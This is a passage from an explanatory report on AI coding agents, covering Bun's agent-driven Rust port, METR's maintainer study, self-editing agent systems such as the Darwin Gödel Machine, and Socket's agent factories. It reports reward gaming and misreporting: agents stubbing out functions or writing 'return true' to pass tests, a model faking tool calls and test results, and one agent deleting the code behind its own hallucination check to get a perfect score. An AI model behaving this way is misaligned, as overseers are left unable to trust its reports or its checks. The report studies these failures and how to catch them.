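The port also fixed 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. In one test, a program that packaged the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory with the Zig version and 609 MB with the Rust version. Prisma, an outside company that runs a hosting service on Bun, also saw lower memory use. A script that drove the old version past 900 MiB at around its 96th repetition ran 4,096 times on the Rust version, with a peak of about 118 MiB.

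Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable release on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen), a complaint from a longtime user, lists a series of promised dates that passed, beginning with 7 July. The release contained much other work, so the delay does not measure how long the port took to verify, but the 11 days cover only the time until the tests passed.

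Version 1.4 also passes 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun is meant to replace. These results are useful evidence because neither Bun's team nor its agents wrote the tests. But they measure compatibility with Node.js and provide little evidence about memory.

Later faults are harder to attribute. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, lists 166 fixed issues without saying how many came from the port. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log of moving two tools to version 1.4.4, reports four things that broke. One was a data stream that now returns one piece at a time instead of everything waiting to be read. According to the log, Bun publishes a list of incompatible changes, so some of the four may be deliberate.

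### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, had long criticized Bun's code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch every fault in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had missed so many in the Zig code.

This is a good objection to the claim that the tests prove the new code correct. But a port has to meet an easier standard, which is to behave no worse than the original. If the suite misses an old memory leak, the leak may survive the translation, but the port hasn't introduced it. The suite does have to catch new faults, and the 19 regressions show that it missed some. The case for the port therefore rests on several checks. The compiler finds memory errors that the tests miss, and the reviewers could compare the new code with the old. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have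 Written* (2026) defends the port on these grounds and cites its guides, trial run and successive checks as careful engineering.

Kelley also disputes how much of the improvement is due to Rust. Sumner attributes a speed gain of 2–5% to an optimization across programming languages, which Kelley says Zig had supported throughout Bun's existence. Kelley argues that the team could also have made the program smaller without changing languages. He thinks projects get rid of bugs by spending time on them, which Bun had not done. Nobody spent $165,000 of agent time on the Zig code for comparison, so we can't tell from the port how much of the improvement came from the language and how much from finally working on the problem. Sumner says he changed languages because cleanup in Zig depends on programmers remembering it every time. He reports that an earlier attempt to fix one large leak in Zig was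 abandoned for lack of confidence in the change.

Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether the team fuzzed Bun before the port. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Sumner writes that the team did this around the clock, while Kelley says the team told him in calls that it fuzzed nothing. Both could be true if the fuzzing began after those calls, as a commenter on Hacker News suggested. Since the merge, the team has added continuous fuzzing of all Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 pull requests. Agents write these pull requests and people review them.

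### The dispute over unsafe code

Rust guarantees memory safety only where its compiler can check the code. Programmers mark the rest as `unsafe` and take responsibility for it. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated report from the week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that the team could convert about 9,300 to safe code and would have to keep about 4,000, many where Rust calls C or C++ libraries. By July the total was still around 13,000. Sumner said they made up about 4% of the Rust code and expected the share to fall.

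The port made the risky places in the code easier to find. Zig has no `unsafe` keyword, so the old version did not mark them, and a team that wants to reduce the risk now knows where to look. Piirainen takes the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the port failed to deliver the memory safety that justified it, which therefore seems too harsh. But the risk is greater than the blocks' 4% share of the code suggests, because an error in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code uses.

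Functions with the wrong label are a more serious problem. When a Rust function is marked safe, no caller should be able to use it to cause undefined behaviour, which is behaviour the language's rules don't cover, such as reading released memory. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarizes a bug report about a function called `PathString::init`, which discards the information about how long a piece of text will exist. Safe code that called it could end up with a reference to text that was gone. The proposed repair marked the function as unsafe. Bun's audit acknowledges the wider problem, since the first step in its plan is to fix safe functions that are wrong.

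Some defenders argued that a literal translation can only carry over bugs that already existed. A commenter on Hacker News answered that Zig and Rust have different memory rules, so code that was correct in Zig can become incorrect in Rust without any visible change. This matches the pattern in Sumner's regressions. In another Hacker News discussion, a commenter considered wrong labels acceptable during a port and a real problem only if Bun released the code in that state. Claude Code's users received the Rust version about a month after the bug report. Sumner mentions 11 rounds of automated security review and says that Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour, now covers a growing part of the code. He does not say whether the team had corrected all the wrong labels before Claude Code switched.

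### Agents that satisfy the check and not the request

StrongDM's agents wrote `return true` to pass narrow tests, and agents at Bun took a similar shortcut. When Sumner's workflow told them to get every part of the Rust code to compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which the compiler accepts. They also added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the behaviour stopped within hours.

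At Bun, an empty function that got past the reviewers would probably have failed one of the 60,000 tests, which people had written for the Zig version and which required real results. StrongDM had no such tests to back up its early ones. A shortcut is most dangerous at the last check before release, especially if an agent can change that check, including the CI settings that decide what may be merged.

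According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics accused Bun of altering tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statistics list no skipped or deleted tests, but this does not contradict the accusation, because an altered test can still run while requiring less than before.

Not every altered test is evidence of cheating, however. One of Bun's tests required an error message when a file contained tables nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Changing that test would have been reasonable. To settle the accusation, someone would have to compare the old and new versions of each altered test and decide whether the original requirement still mattered. Techzine does not report that anyone did this.

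Neither McCarthy nor Sumner counts how often agents took such shortcuts, so these cases show that gaming happens in real factories but not how common it is. They are probably the crudest cases, because people noticed them. Stanford Law School warns that subtler versions of the `return true` trick will be harder to catch. Code that handles the ten situations in a test suite but mishandles an eleventh would show no obvious sign of the problem, and the agent that wrote it might not have intended to cheat.

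### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

A project should sometimes refuse a change that legitimately passes its tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. The patches addressed bug reports from three Python projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models had written the patches, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

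To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by automated tests. Without it, the gap is 35 points. From the adjusted scores, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

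Some of the refused patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug at all. The mix of these problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where its patches passed the tests without fixing the problem. The later improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

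These figures probably make agents look worse than they would in a good factory. Each agent had one attempt and got no comments, whereas a human developer, Nora or Lopopolo's agents would normally revise the patch after a review. The maintainers worked without CI on old bug reports. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers small changes (the human patches averaged about 17 lines) and no models from 2026. Test scores also appeared to rise 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, but this trend is weak and depends on which models are included.

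A newer benchmark suggests that the gap has not closed on difficult work. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode around criteria that maintainers wrote for accepting a change. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), an article by another vendor, reports that the best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, met those criteria on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. These tasks were chosen to be difficult, so the figure doesn't show how often maintainers would accept an agent's everyday work.

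Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request are written to check one particular change and may reject an equally good alternative. METR looked for this problem in 27 bug reports and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. In its sample, the tests were much more often too lenient. For a factory, an overly strict test mainly wastes agents' time, unless it leads them to imitate the expected solution instead of writing a better one.

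Patches that break other code or leave the bug in place matter even if no person will ever read the code. Supporters of dark factories might argue that a maintainer's taste is then irrelevant, which is true of naming conventions. But untidy code may cause trouble even when only agents work on it. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's agents copied bad patterns they found in the repository, and in Anthropic's compiler, new features often broke old ones. StrongDM's scenarios would detect such a fault once it changed what a user sees, but they would not show that each new change was taking the agents longer than the last.

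## Agents that rewrite their own code, and whether the gains compound

When an agent fails, engineers at OpenAI and Abnormal look for the missing rule, tool or document and add it. A harness is a program, so a coding agent can make such changes too, including to its own harness, and the gains might then compound. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this idea.

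The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a real coding agent, because the effect of a new tool depends on how a particular model uses it. The Darwin version instead tests each change on coding tasks and keeps many variants, as in evolution. It changes only the harness and leaves the model's weights fixed, so a run searches for better ways to use the same model.

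### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and had two tools. One ran commands. The other could view or overwrite files, but only whole files, so correcting a line with it meant writing out the entire file again. This agent was the first entry in an archive, and each round then went as follows:

1. **Pick a parent.** The program draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few children.
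2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Edit.** The parent carries out the proposal on its own harness, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
5. **Store.** A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

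The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight. If *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code, then

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the program is 2.7 times as likely to pick it. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.05, so it still has a small chance of being picked. That chance mattered, because the line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports, includes two agents that scored worse than their parents.

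### What 80 rounds achieved

After 80 rounds of search, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. That roughly matched the best open-source harness the benchmark's team had checked, the human-designed OpenHands, which solved 51% of the same 200 tasks with the same model.

The agent made changes to its own code that would not surprise a programmer. It added ways to view selected lines and replace a single passage. It began checking whether its fix was empty or changed only test files, and trying again if so. It also began producing several solutions and having a model choose the best. Some of these changes use more computation per task, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the original. Part of the 30-point gain may therefore come from spending more on each bug.

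The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of programming exercises in six languages. For these, the agents used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 exercises used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was about a third smaller, as one would expect after choosing the best of many agents by their scores on a small set.

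To find out which parts of the method mattered, the experimenters ran simpler versions:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for whether the gains compound. In that version the harnesses still improve, but the editor that changes them does not. It achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the gain didn't need an agent that gets better at improving itself. Getting better at self-improvement accounts for at most the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10 on Polyglot.

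Even those points are uncertain. One run of the full system on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but not on the same budget. The full system probably cost more partly because 51.3% of its children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% with the fixed editor, and only working children go on to the more expensive tests. The score of 50% also comes from a single run. On Polyglot, where testing is cheap, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a 10-point difference there is unlikely to be luck unless the simpler version varies much more.

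### Moving the improved harness elsewhere

If the search had only learned the quirks of one benchmark or one model, the improved harness would be useless elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried it in new settings:

| Where the harness evolved | Where it was tested | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
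| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The harness from SWE-bench gained more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model it had evolved on, perhaps because the newer model could make better use of the tools. The last two rows do not convincingly show that the improvements generalize, though Zhang and colleagues also take them as evidence of this. A gain of 1.3 points on Polyglot's 225 exercises is about three exercises, so the harness lost nearly everything it had gained with o3-mini when it was run with another model.

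### An agent that removed its own check

In a further experiment, the agents raised a score for avoiding made-up tool calls instead of a coding benchmark score. When its context window was very full, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its output, including a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a harness that prevented this.

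To detect faked tool calls automatically, the researchers had the harness insert special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to two points on each of three tasks, and the instructions prohibited changing the markers.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits in its line of descent by removing the code that inserted the markers. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing, but the faked calls continued. A factory that kept whichever agent scored highest would have chosen this one over another that scored 1.67 and did reduce the problem, partly by deleting invented tool results from the text.

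The experimenters had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found such tricks more frequent when they left it visible. Hiding the code was not enough in this case because the detector relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit. A self-editing agent needs a check whose code and inputs are both out of its reach. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a later system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

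### Simpler ways to self-edit

A month before the Darwin Gödel Machine, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) presented SICA, an agent that also edits its own codebase. SICA has no comparable open-ended search and builds on the best agent so far, like the simpler version in the second row of the table. Its score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%, and the average time per problem fell slightly.

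Robeyns and colleagues struggled to get their agent, SICA, to propose changes that were both new and workable, and a poor idea early in a run could limit the later changes built on it. Much of the early improvement came from editing files faster and running at lower cost, gains that usually show up less in SWE-bench scores. They found the method most useful for long tasks, where a harness helps a model more. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies saturation of the agent framework as SICA's critical negative result.

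*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) tests whether an agent can improve during a task by writing new tools for itself. This approach needs no two-week search beforehand. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4%. The gain is much smaller than SICA's, but the starting agent already solved most of the tasks.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

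The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption and found only weak support for it. The measures that the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA use to choose a parent agent had correlations of between 0.27 and 0.44 with the eventual performance of that agent's descendants. An agent with a high score may therefore have worse descendants than a mediocre one.

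The Huxley machine therefore ranks an agent by its whole family. Count every test that the agent and all its descendants have taken, and let *P* be the number they passed and *F* the number they failed. Then

pooled pass rate = *P* / (*P* + *F*)

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its two children pass 4 each, so the family passes 20 of 60, or 33%. Agent B passes 8 of 20 and its children pass 12 and 13, so its family passes 33 of 60, or 55%. The Darwin machine's formula would make A 2.7 times as likely as B to become a parent again. The Huxley machine favours B, whose edits have produced agents better than itself.

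For each agent, the method draws a random value from the range of rates that are plausible given the record of the agent's family, then picks the agent with the highest draw. It doesn't simply take the family with the highest rate, because a rate based on a few tests could easily be luck. Families with little evidence have a wide range, so they still get chances. The ranges narrow towards the end of the run, when there is less time to benefit from exploring.

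The Huxley machine also separates testing from editing. It assigns tests one at a time, so it can stop testing a child that looks hopeless. Under the older methods, a new child takes a whole set of tests at once, even if it fails the first nine.

The pooled rate correlated with the descendants' eventual success at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent scored 56.7%, compared with 50% and 53.3% for the two older methods, and the search used less than half the processor time. The difference in scores is small, because the test had only 60 tasks and the best agent solved 34 of them, compared with 32 for the better of the older methods.

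Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level, meaning that one of their agents, running on GPT-5, matched the best officially checked human-designed harnesses on the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. They did not compare the agent with human programmers.

They also prove that a search with perfect knowledge of each family's potential could act as a Gödel machine would, in a simplified setting where only the final agent's score matters and proofs use no resources. Potential there means the expected score of the best descendant. The pooled rate averages over all descendants, so a family with one excellent agent and many failures could get a low rate. The Huxley machine reduces this problem by testing good agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

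### Learning from more than one failure

All of these searches base an edit on one failed task, so an agent can mistake an accident for a general weakness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents and give the editor more evidence. In addition to the usual edit after a single failure, there are two new kinds:

- The agent compares its attempts at two different tasks. If it failed both because it never ran the existing tests, for instance, that is probably a general habit.
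- The agent compares its own attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line. If the other agent succeeded, it looks for what that agent did differently and adapts the idea to its own harness.

Neither needs extra testing, because the archive already holds the records. The program only directs new tests towards tasks that some agent has failed, so that more agents attempt the same tasks.

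Liu and colleagues started the Huxley and Mendel machines with the same agent, ran both on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and allowed each 24 edits and 200 tests. They also took the harnesses that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on two harder benchmarks of repository work.

| Benchmark | First agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
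| Polyglot (subset) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, harness from Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, harness from Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel machine scored highest in every comparison, and its Polyglot harness, unlike the Huxley machine's, helped on tasks it had not evolved on. Harnesses that evolved on SWE-bench Verified also worked with other models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the initial agent scored 45%, the Huxley harness 70% and the Mendel harness 75%.

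The ranking of the two methods is less certain than it appears in the table. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel machine leads by three tasks. The search had only 200 tests for 25 agents, an average of eight each, so it often chose between agents on very little evidence. Without the comparison between different lines, the Mendel machine scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley machine's 77.9%, even though it still had one of the two new kinds of edit and the Huxley machine had neither. Chance may therefore move a result by several points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs, since a SWE-bench search took about 96 hours on eight H100 graphics cards.

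These scores are also not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The Mendel machine reached 78.3% and the Darwin machine 50%, but the Mendel machine started at 68.3% because its first agent ran on a newer model.

### One version at a time

An archive of competing agents suits research, but a company that relies on an agent needs to know that a new version will still do what the old one did. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) treats the agent like any other software product, with a single line of versions and one release candidate per round.

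The system first runs the current agent on every development task. A critic model then reads the records and describes what went wrong, such as a missing step or a badly formed tool call. The critic is not shown the agent's code, to keep it from attributing failures to how the agent works. A script counts how often each kind of failure occurs, and the system prepares one set of changes aimed at the most common. Finally, the system runs the changed agent on the same tasks and lists which failed tasks now pass and which passing tasks now fail, giving more weight to the new failures.

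On StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, the 11 rounds went like this:

| Round | Newly fixed | Newly broken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | Accepted |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | Accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | Rejected |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | Accepted |
| 5 | 18 | 4 | Accepted |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | Accepted |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | Rejected |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | Accepted |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | Accepted |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | Accepted |
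| 11 | 2 | 3 | Rejected |

The candidate in round 3 fixed more cases than any other and would have raised the overall score by 14 cases. The gate rejected it because it broke 28 cases that had worked. Giving up the gain is sensible for a factory whose users depend on those cases.

The gate seems to lower the agent's score only slightly. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the agent scored 34.2% on unseen tasks with the gate and 35.0% without it. The share of working cases that broke was 3.1% with the gate and 14.8% without it. Four of the versions accepted without the gate were bad releases, compared with none with it. This last result is less impressive than it sounds, because a bad release was defined as one that broke too many cases, and the gate is designed to reject those.

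AgentDevel doubled the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, from 15% to 30%, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The starting score was low, since the Darwin machine's first agent scored 20% with a much older model, so some of the gain may have come from repairing a poor harness. On WebArena, the final agent passed 78.5% of its development tasks but only 34.2% of the unseen ones. The two figures may be based on different measures of success, but a gap this large suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the development tasks.

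### How far to trust gains on SWE-bench

Most of these results rest on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI now considers unfit for measuring coding ability. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models had often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI (2026), a research organization that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

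The two faults make each other worse. A model that has memorised the original fix will pass even a test that accepts only that fix. A search that keeps the highest-scoring harnesses may therefore favour those that help the model recall memorised fixes.

Exposure to a benchmark's solutions during training distorts a before-and-after comparison less than a ranking of models, because the first and last agents run on the same model and so had the same exposure. A rise from 20% to 50% would be hard to explain by exposure alone. But an agent that makes several attempts has more chances to reproduce a fix the model saw in training, so exposure could still account for some of the gain.

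The evidence for the Darwin machine has two further weaknesses. First, its diagnosing model could see the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues manually checked the logs and edits and found no agent with hard-coded answers, but a less obvious influence would be harder to spot. Second, the 200 tasks came from only three Python projects, and the first 60 came from two of them, Django and Sphinx. A harness that improved specifically at fixing Django bugs could therefore appear to have improved at fixing bugs in general.

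A score near 50% on 60 tasks also has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the differences of three to five points between methods could be noise. The large gains over the first agents are much too big to be explained that way. The transfer tests are the best evidence that the gains are real, especially the Mendel machine's ten-point gain on SWE-bench Pro after a search that used only Polyglot. But transfer scores still measure only whether patches pass tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

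### Two patterns of growth

Suppose each round of self-editing makes an agent 10% better. After ten rounds it is 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59 times as good as it was at the start. Now suppose the first round still brings 10%, but each later round brings half the gain of the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on). After ten rounds the agent is only 1.21 times as good, and further rounds add almost nothing. After three rounds the totals are still fairly similar, at 1.33 and 1.18, so a short run is not enough to distinguish the two cases reliably.

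Long-term progress depends on the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's. If the ratio stays at 1, the gains compound steadily. If it stays above 1, progress speeds up, which is what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement. If it stays below 1, progress levels off, even though every round is an improvement.

Of these systems, only AgentDevel has a full series of gains that is easy to read. The number of newly fixed cases fell from 38 to 5 over its accepted rounds, and each round fixed on average about three quarters as many cases as the one before. The gains followed the levelling pattern even though the agent still had failures to fix, since more than half of the cases that failed at the start still failed at the end. AgentDevel is a weak test of recursion, however, because Claude Code, which made the edits, stayed the same throughout. It resembles the Darwin machine's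 version with a fixed editor, whose gains also tapered off quickly.

The full Darwin machine kept improving for longer, which is the best evidence here that better editors help sustain progress, but it does not establish that the gains compound. The score rose to 2.5 times its starting value over 80 rounds, and no benchmark could show another 2.5-fold increase because the score would exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

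Results from other systems suggest that a harness adds less when the agent is already good. The table lists the systems for which *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* gives scores before and after a change to the harness, and the two that Liu and colleagues tested. The last column shows the share of the first agent's failures that the improved agent eliminated, which is fairer to systems that started with high scores.

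| System | Before | After | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 17.0% | 53.0% | 43% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| HarnessFix | 45.3% | 57.3% | 22% |
| Huxley Gödel Machine | 68.3% | 73.3% | 16% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% |
| MemCoder | 68.4% | 77.8% | 30% |
| Live-SWE-agent | 70.6% | 75.4% | 16% |
| SWE-Pruner | 70.6% | 72.0% | 5% |

The two systems with the weakest first agents gained the most by either measure. The pattern is loose and could have other causes, since the systems differ in their models, tasks and budgets. The faulty tests may also hold down scores near the top. But the pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that newer models do well on current benchmarks with simpler harnesses. They expect that harder tasks will still need tools, external memory and parallel work.

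A better coding agent may not automatically be better at improving agents. In the Huxley experiments, an agent's own score was a weak predictor of how well its descendants would do. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Darwin machine, which relies on a step written by people to turn a failure into an instruction. The agents cannot change this step, so recursive improvement depends on coding skill carrying over to self-editing. *Hyperagents* lets agents edit that step too. If the fixed step limited the Darwin machine, making it editable should let gains continue for longer, though a system that can rewrite how it improves can also make itself worse at improving.

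To test compounding directly, researchers could give the first and last agents the same budget and have each improve a fresh copy of the same third agent. If the last agent produced larger gains, self-editing would have made it better at improving agents, regardless of its own benchmark score. The Darwin machine's comparison with its fixed-editor version comes close, but the two editors worked on different families of agents and spent different amounts.

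### When the model helps to build its successor

All of these searches are limited because the model never learns anything, and no edit to the harness can change that. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), notes that changes to the harness are quicker to make and easier to undo than training. But training makes the gain part of the model, which can then use it across many kinds of task.

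Small experiments have trained models on their own work. Agent-RLVR trained a model on its guided retries at failed tasks, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* reports that its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.4% to 22.4%. Sol-Ver, which has a model generate its own practice material, raised a score on another coding benchmark from 18.2% to 27.2%. A single before-and-after comparison cannot show whether a second round of training would improve the score as much as the first.

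At the companies that build the largest models, people are part of a wider loop in which a model writes some of the code and runs some of the experiments that lead to the next model. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic uses an R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

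Both figures have risen very quickly, but they are Anthropic's own, and the company used its own models to make the ratings behind the index. They also measure who does the work rather than how fast it goes. Amdahl's law, which limits the speed-up from adding agents, applies here too. If 26% of the work, measured in time, took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead. It could also be smaller, because Claude's share does take time and people have to check the results.

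The share of merged code is even harder to convert into an estimate of speed because, as with the pull requests from Symphony, the amount of code can grow faster than the amount of useful work. Researchers also spend much of their time choosing experiments and waiting for them to run, and more code does little to shorten the wait if the experiments compete for the same processors.

Neither share can exceed 100%, so both must eventually level off, as benchmark scores do, whether or not progress is compounding. The ratio between successive gains applies to models as well as harnesses, with each new model counting as one round. To estimate it, Anthropic would have to compare several generations and report how much each improved, how long it took, and how much computing power and human labour it required. Without those figures, readers couldn't tell whether acceleration came from a larger budget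 or a more helpful model.

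## When a factory writes its own tasks and checks

The experiments on self-editing agents mostly used tasks that researchers had chosen and tests that the agents could not change. In a working factory, agents can often file tickets for one another and edit the tests and CI settings that determine which changes can merge, so reported progress could rise without the product getting better. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments reached a perfect score by disabling its own check.

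*Instant Software Factories*, by Wenxin Jiang and Mikola Lysenko of the security company Socket, seems to be the most detailed study of this problem. It covers two of Socket's own factories, each observed for about two weeks.

### Two factories at Socket

The first factory maintains a command-line tool that applies security patches to the outside packages a program depends on. The tool has to support nine package registries and about 20 package managers, so a fix can easily work for one and fail for another. About 30 scheduled agents coordinate only through a shared GitHub board. Socket's team set them up by hand over 11 days. The prompt for setting up such a factory automatically came later, and Jiang and Lysenko had not tested it when they published.

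The second factory repairs a testing system that Socket uses to check patches for open-source packages. The system attacks each patched package and runs regression tests, but 28% of repeated checks ended without a verdict. The factory's agents run as continuous services and share a database of defects. A scout sorts failures into types, a fixer opens a pull request, a verifier reruns the checks, and a judge rejects any fix that would help only one package. A recovery agent restarts blocked runs.

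| | Command-line tool | Testing system |
|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinate through | GitHub | A database of defects |
| Problems recorded | 704 new issues | 134 types of defect |
| Problems fixed | 450 (64%) | 21 (16%) |
| Agent cost per merged change | $17 | $41 |
| Fixes known to have failed | At least 25 of 450 (5.6%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

In the first factory, merges rose from 2.2 a day to about 35 after the agents started, with a peak of 115 on day nine. The study cannot establish what caused the increase because it had no control group, agents were added over most of its 15 days, and the maintainer changed their instructions 16 times. The $17 figure comes from a single day with 69 merges and excludes the cost of CI.

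The table doesn't show which design is better, because the two factories do different work. People also amended seven of the second factory's 21 fixes, and its operators stopped it on day 16. The failures were also counted differently, since the 25 are the ones somebody noticed by day 17, while the 3 of 14 come from running fixes again. With so few fixes, the true share in the second factory could plausibly be from about 8% to 48%. Still, the difference is a reason to suspect that 5.6% is too low.

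Both factories kept human approval, so the study provides no evidence of how either would behave without it. In the first factory, a second person approved 534 of the 541 merged pull requests, and one reviewer approved 502 without requesting any changes.

### How measured progress can outrun the product

Jiang and Lysenko describe a factory at time t by its product P, its backlog B and its checks E. Measured progress is whatever the checks report about the other two:

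measured progress = Eₜ(Pₜ, Bₜ)

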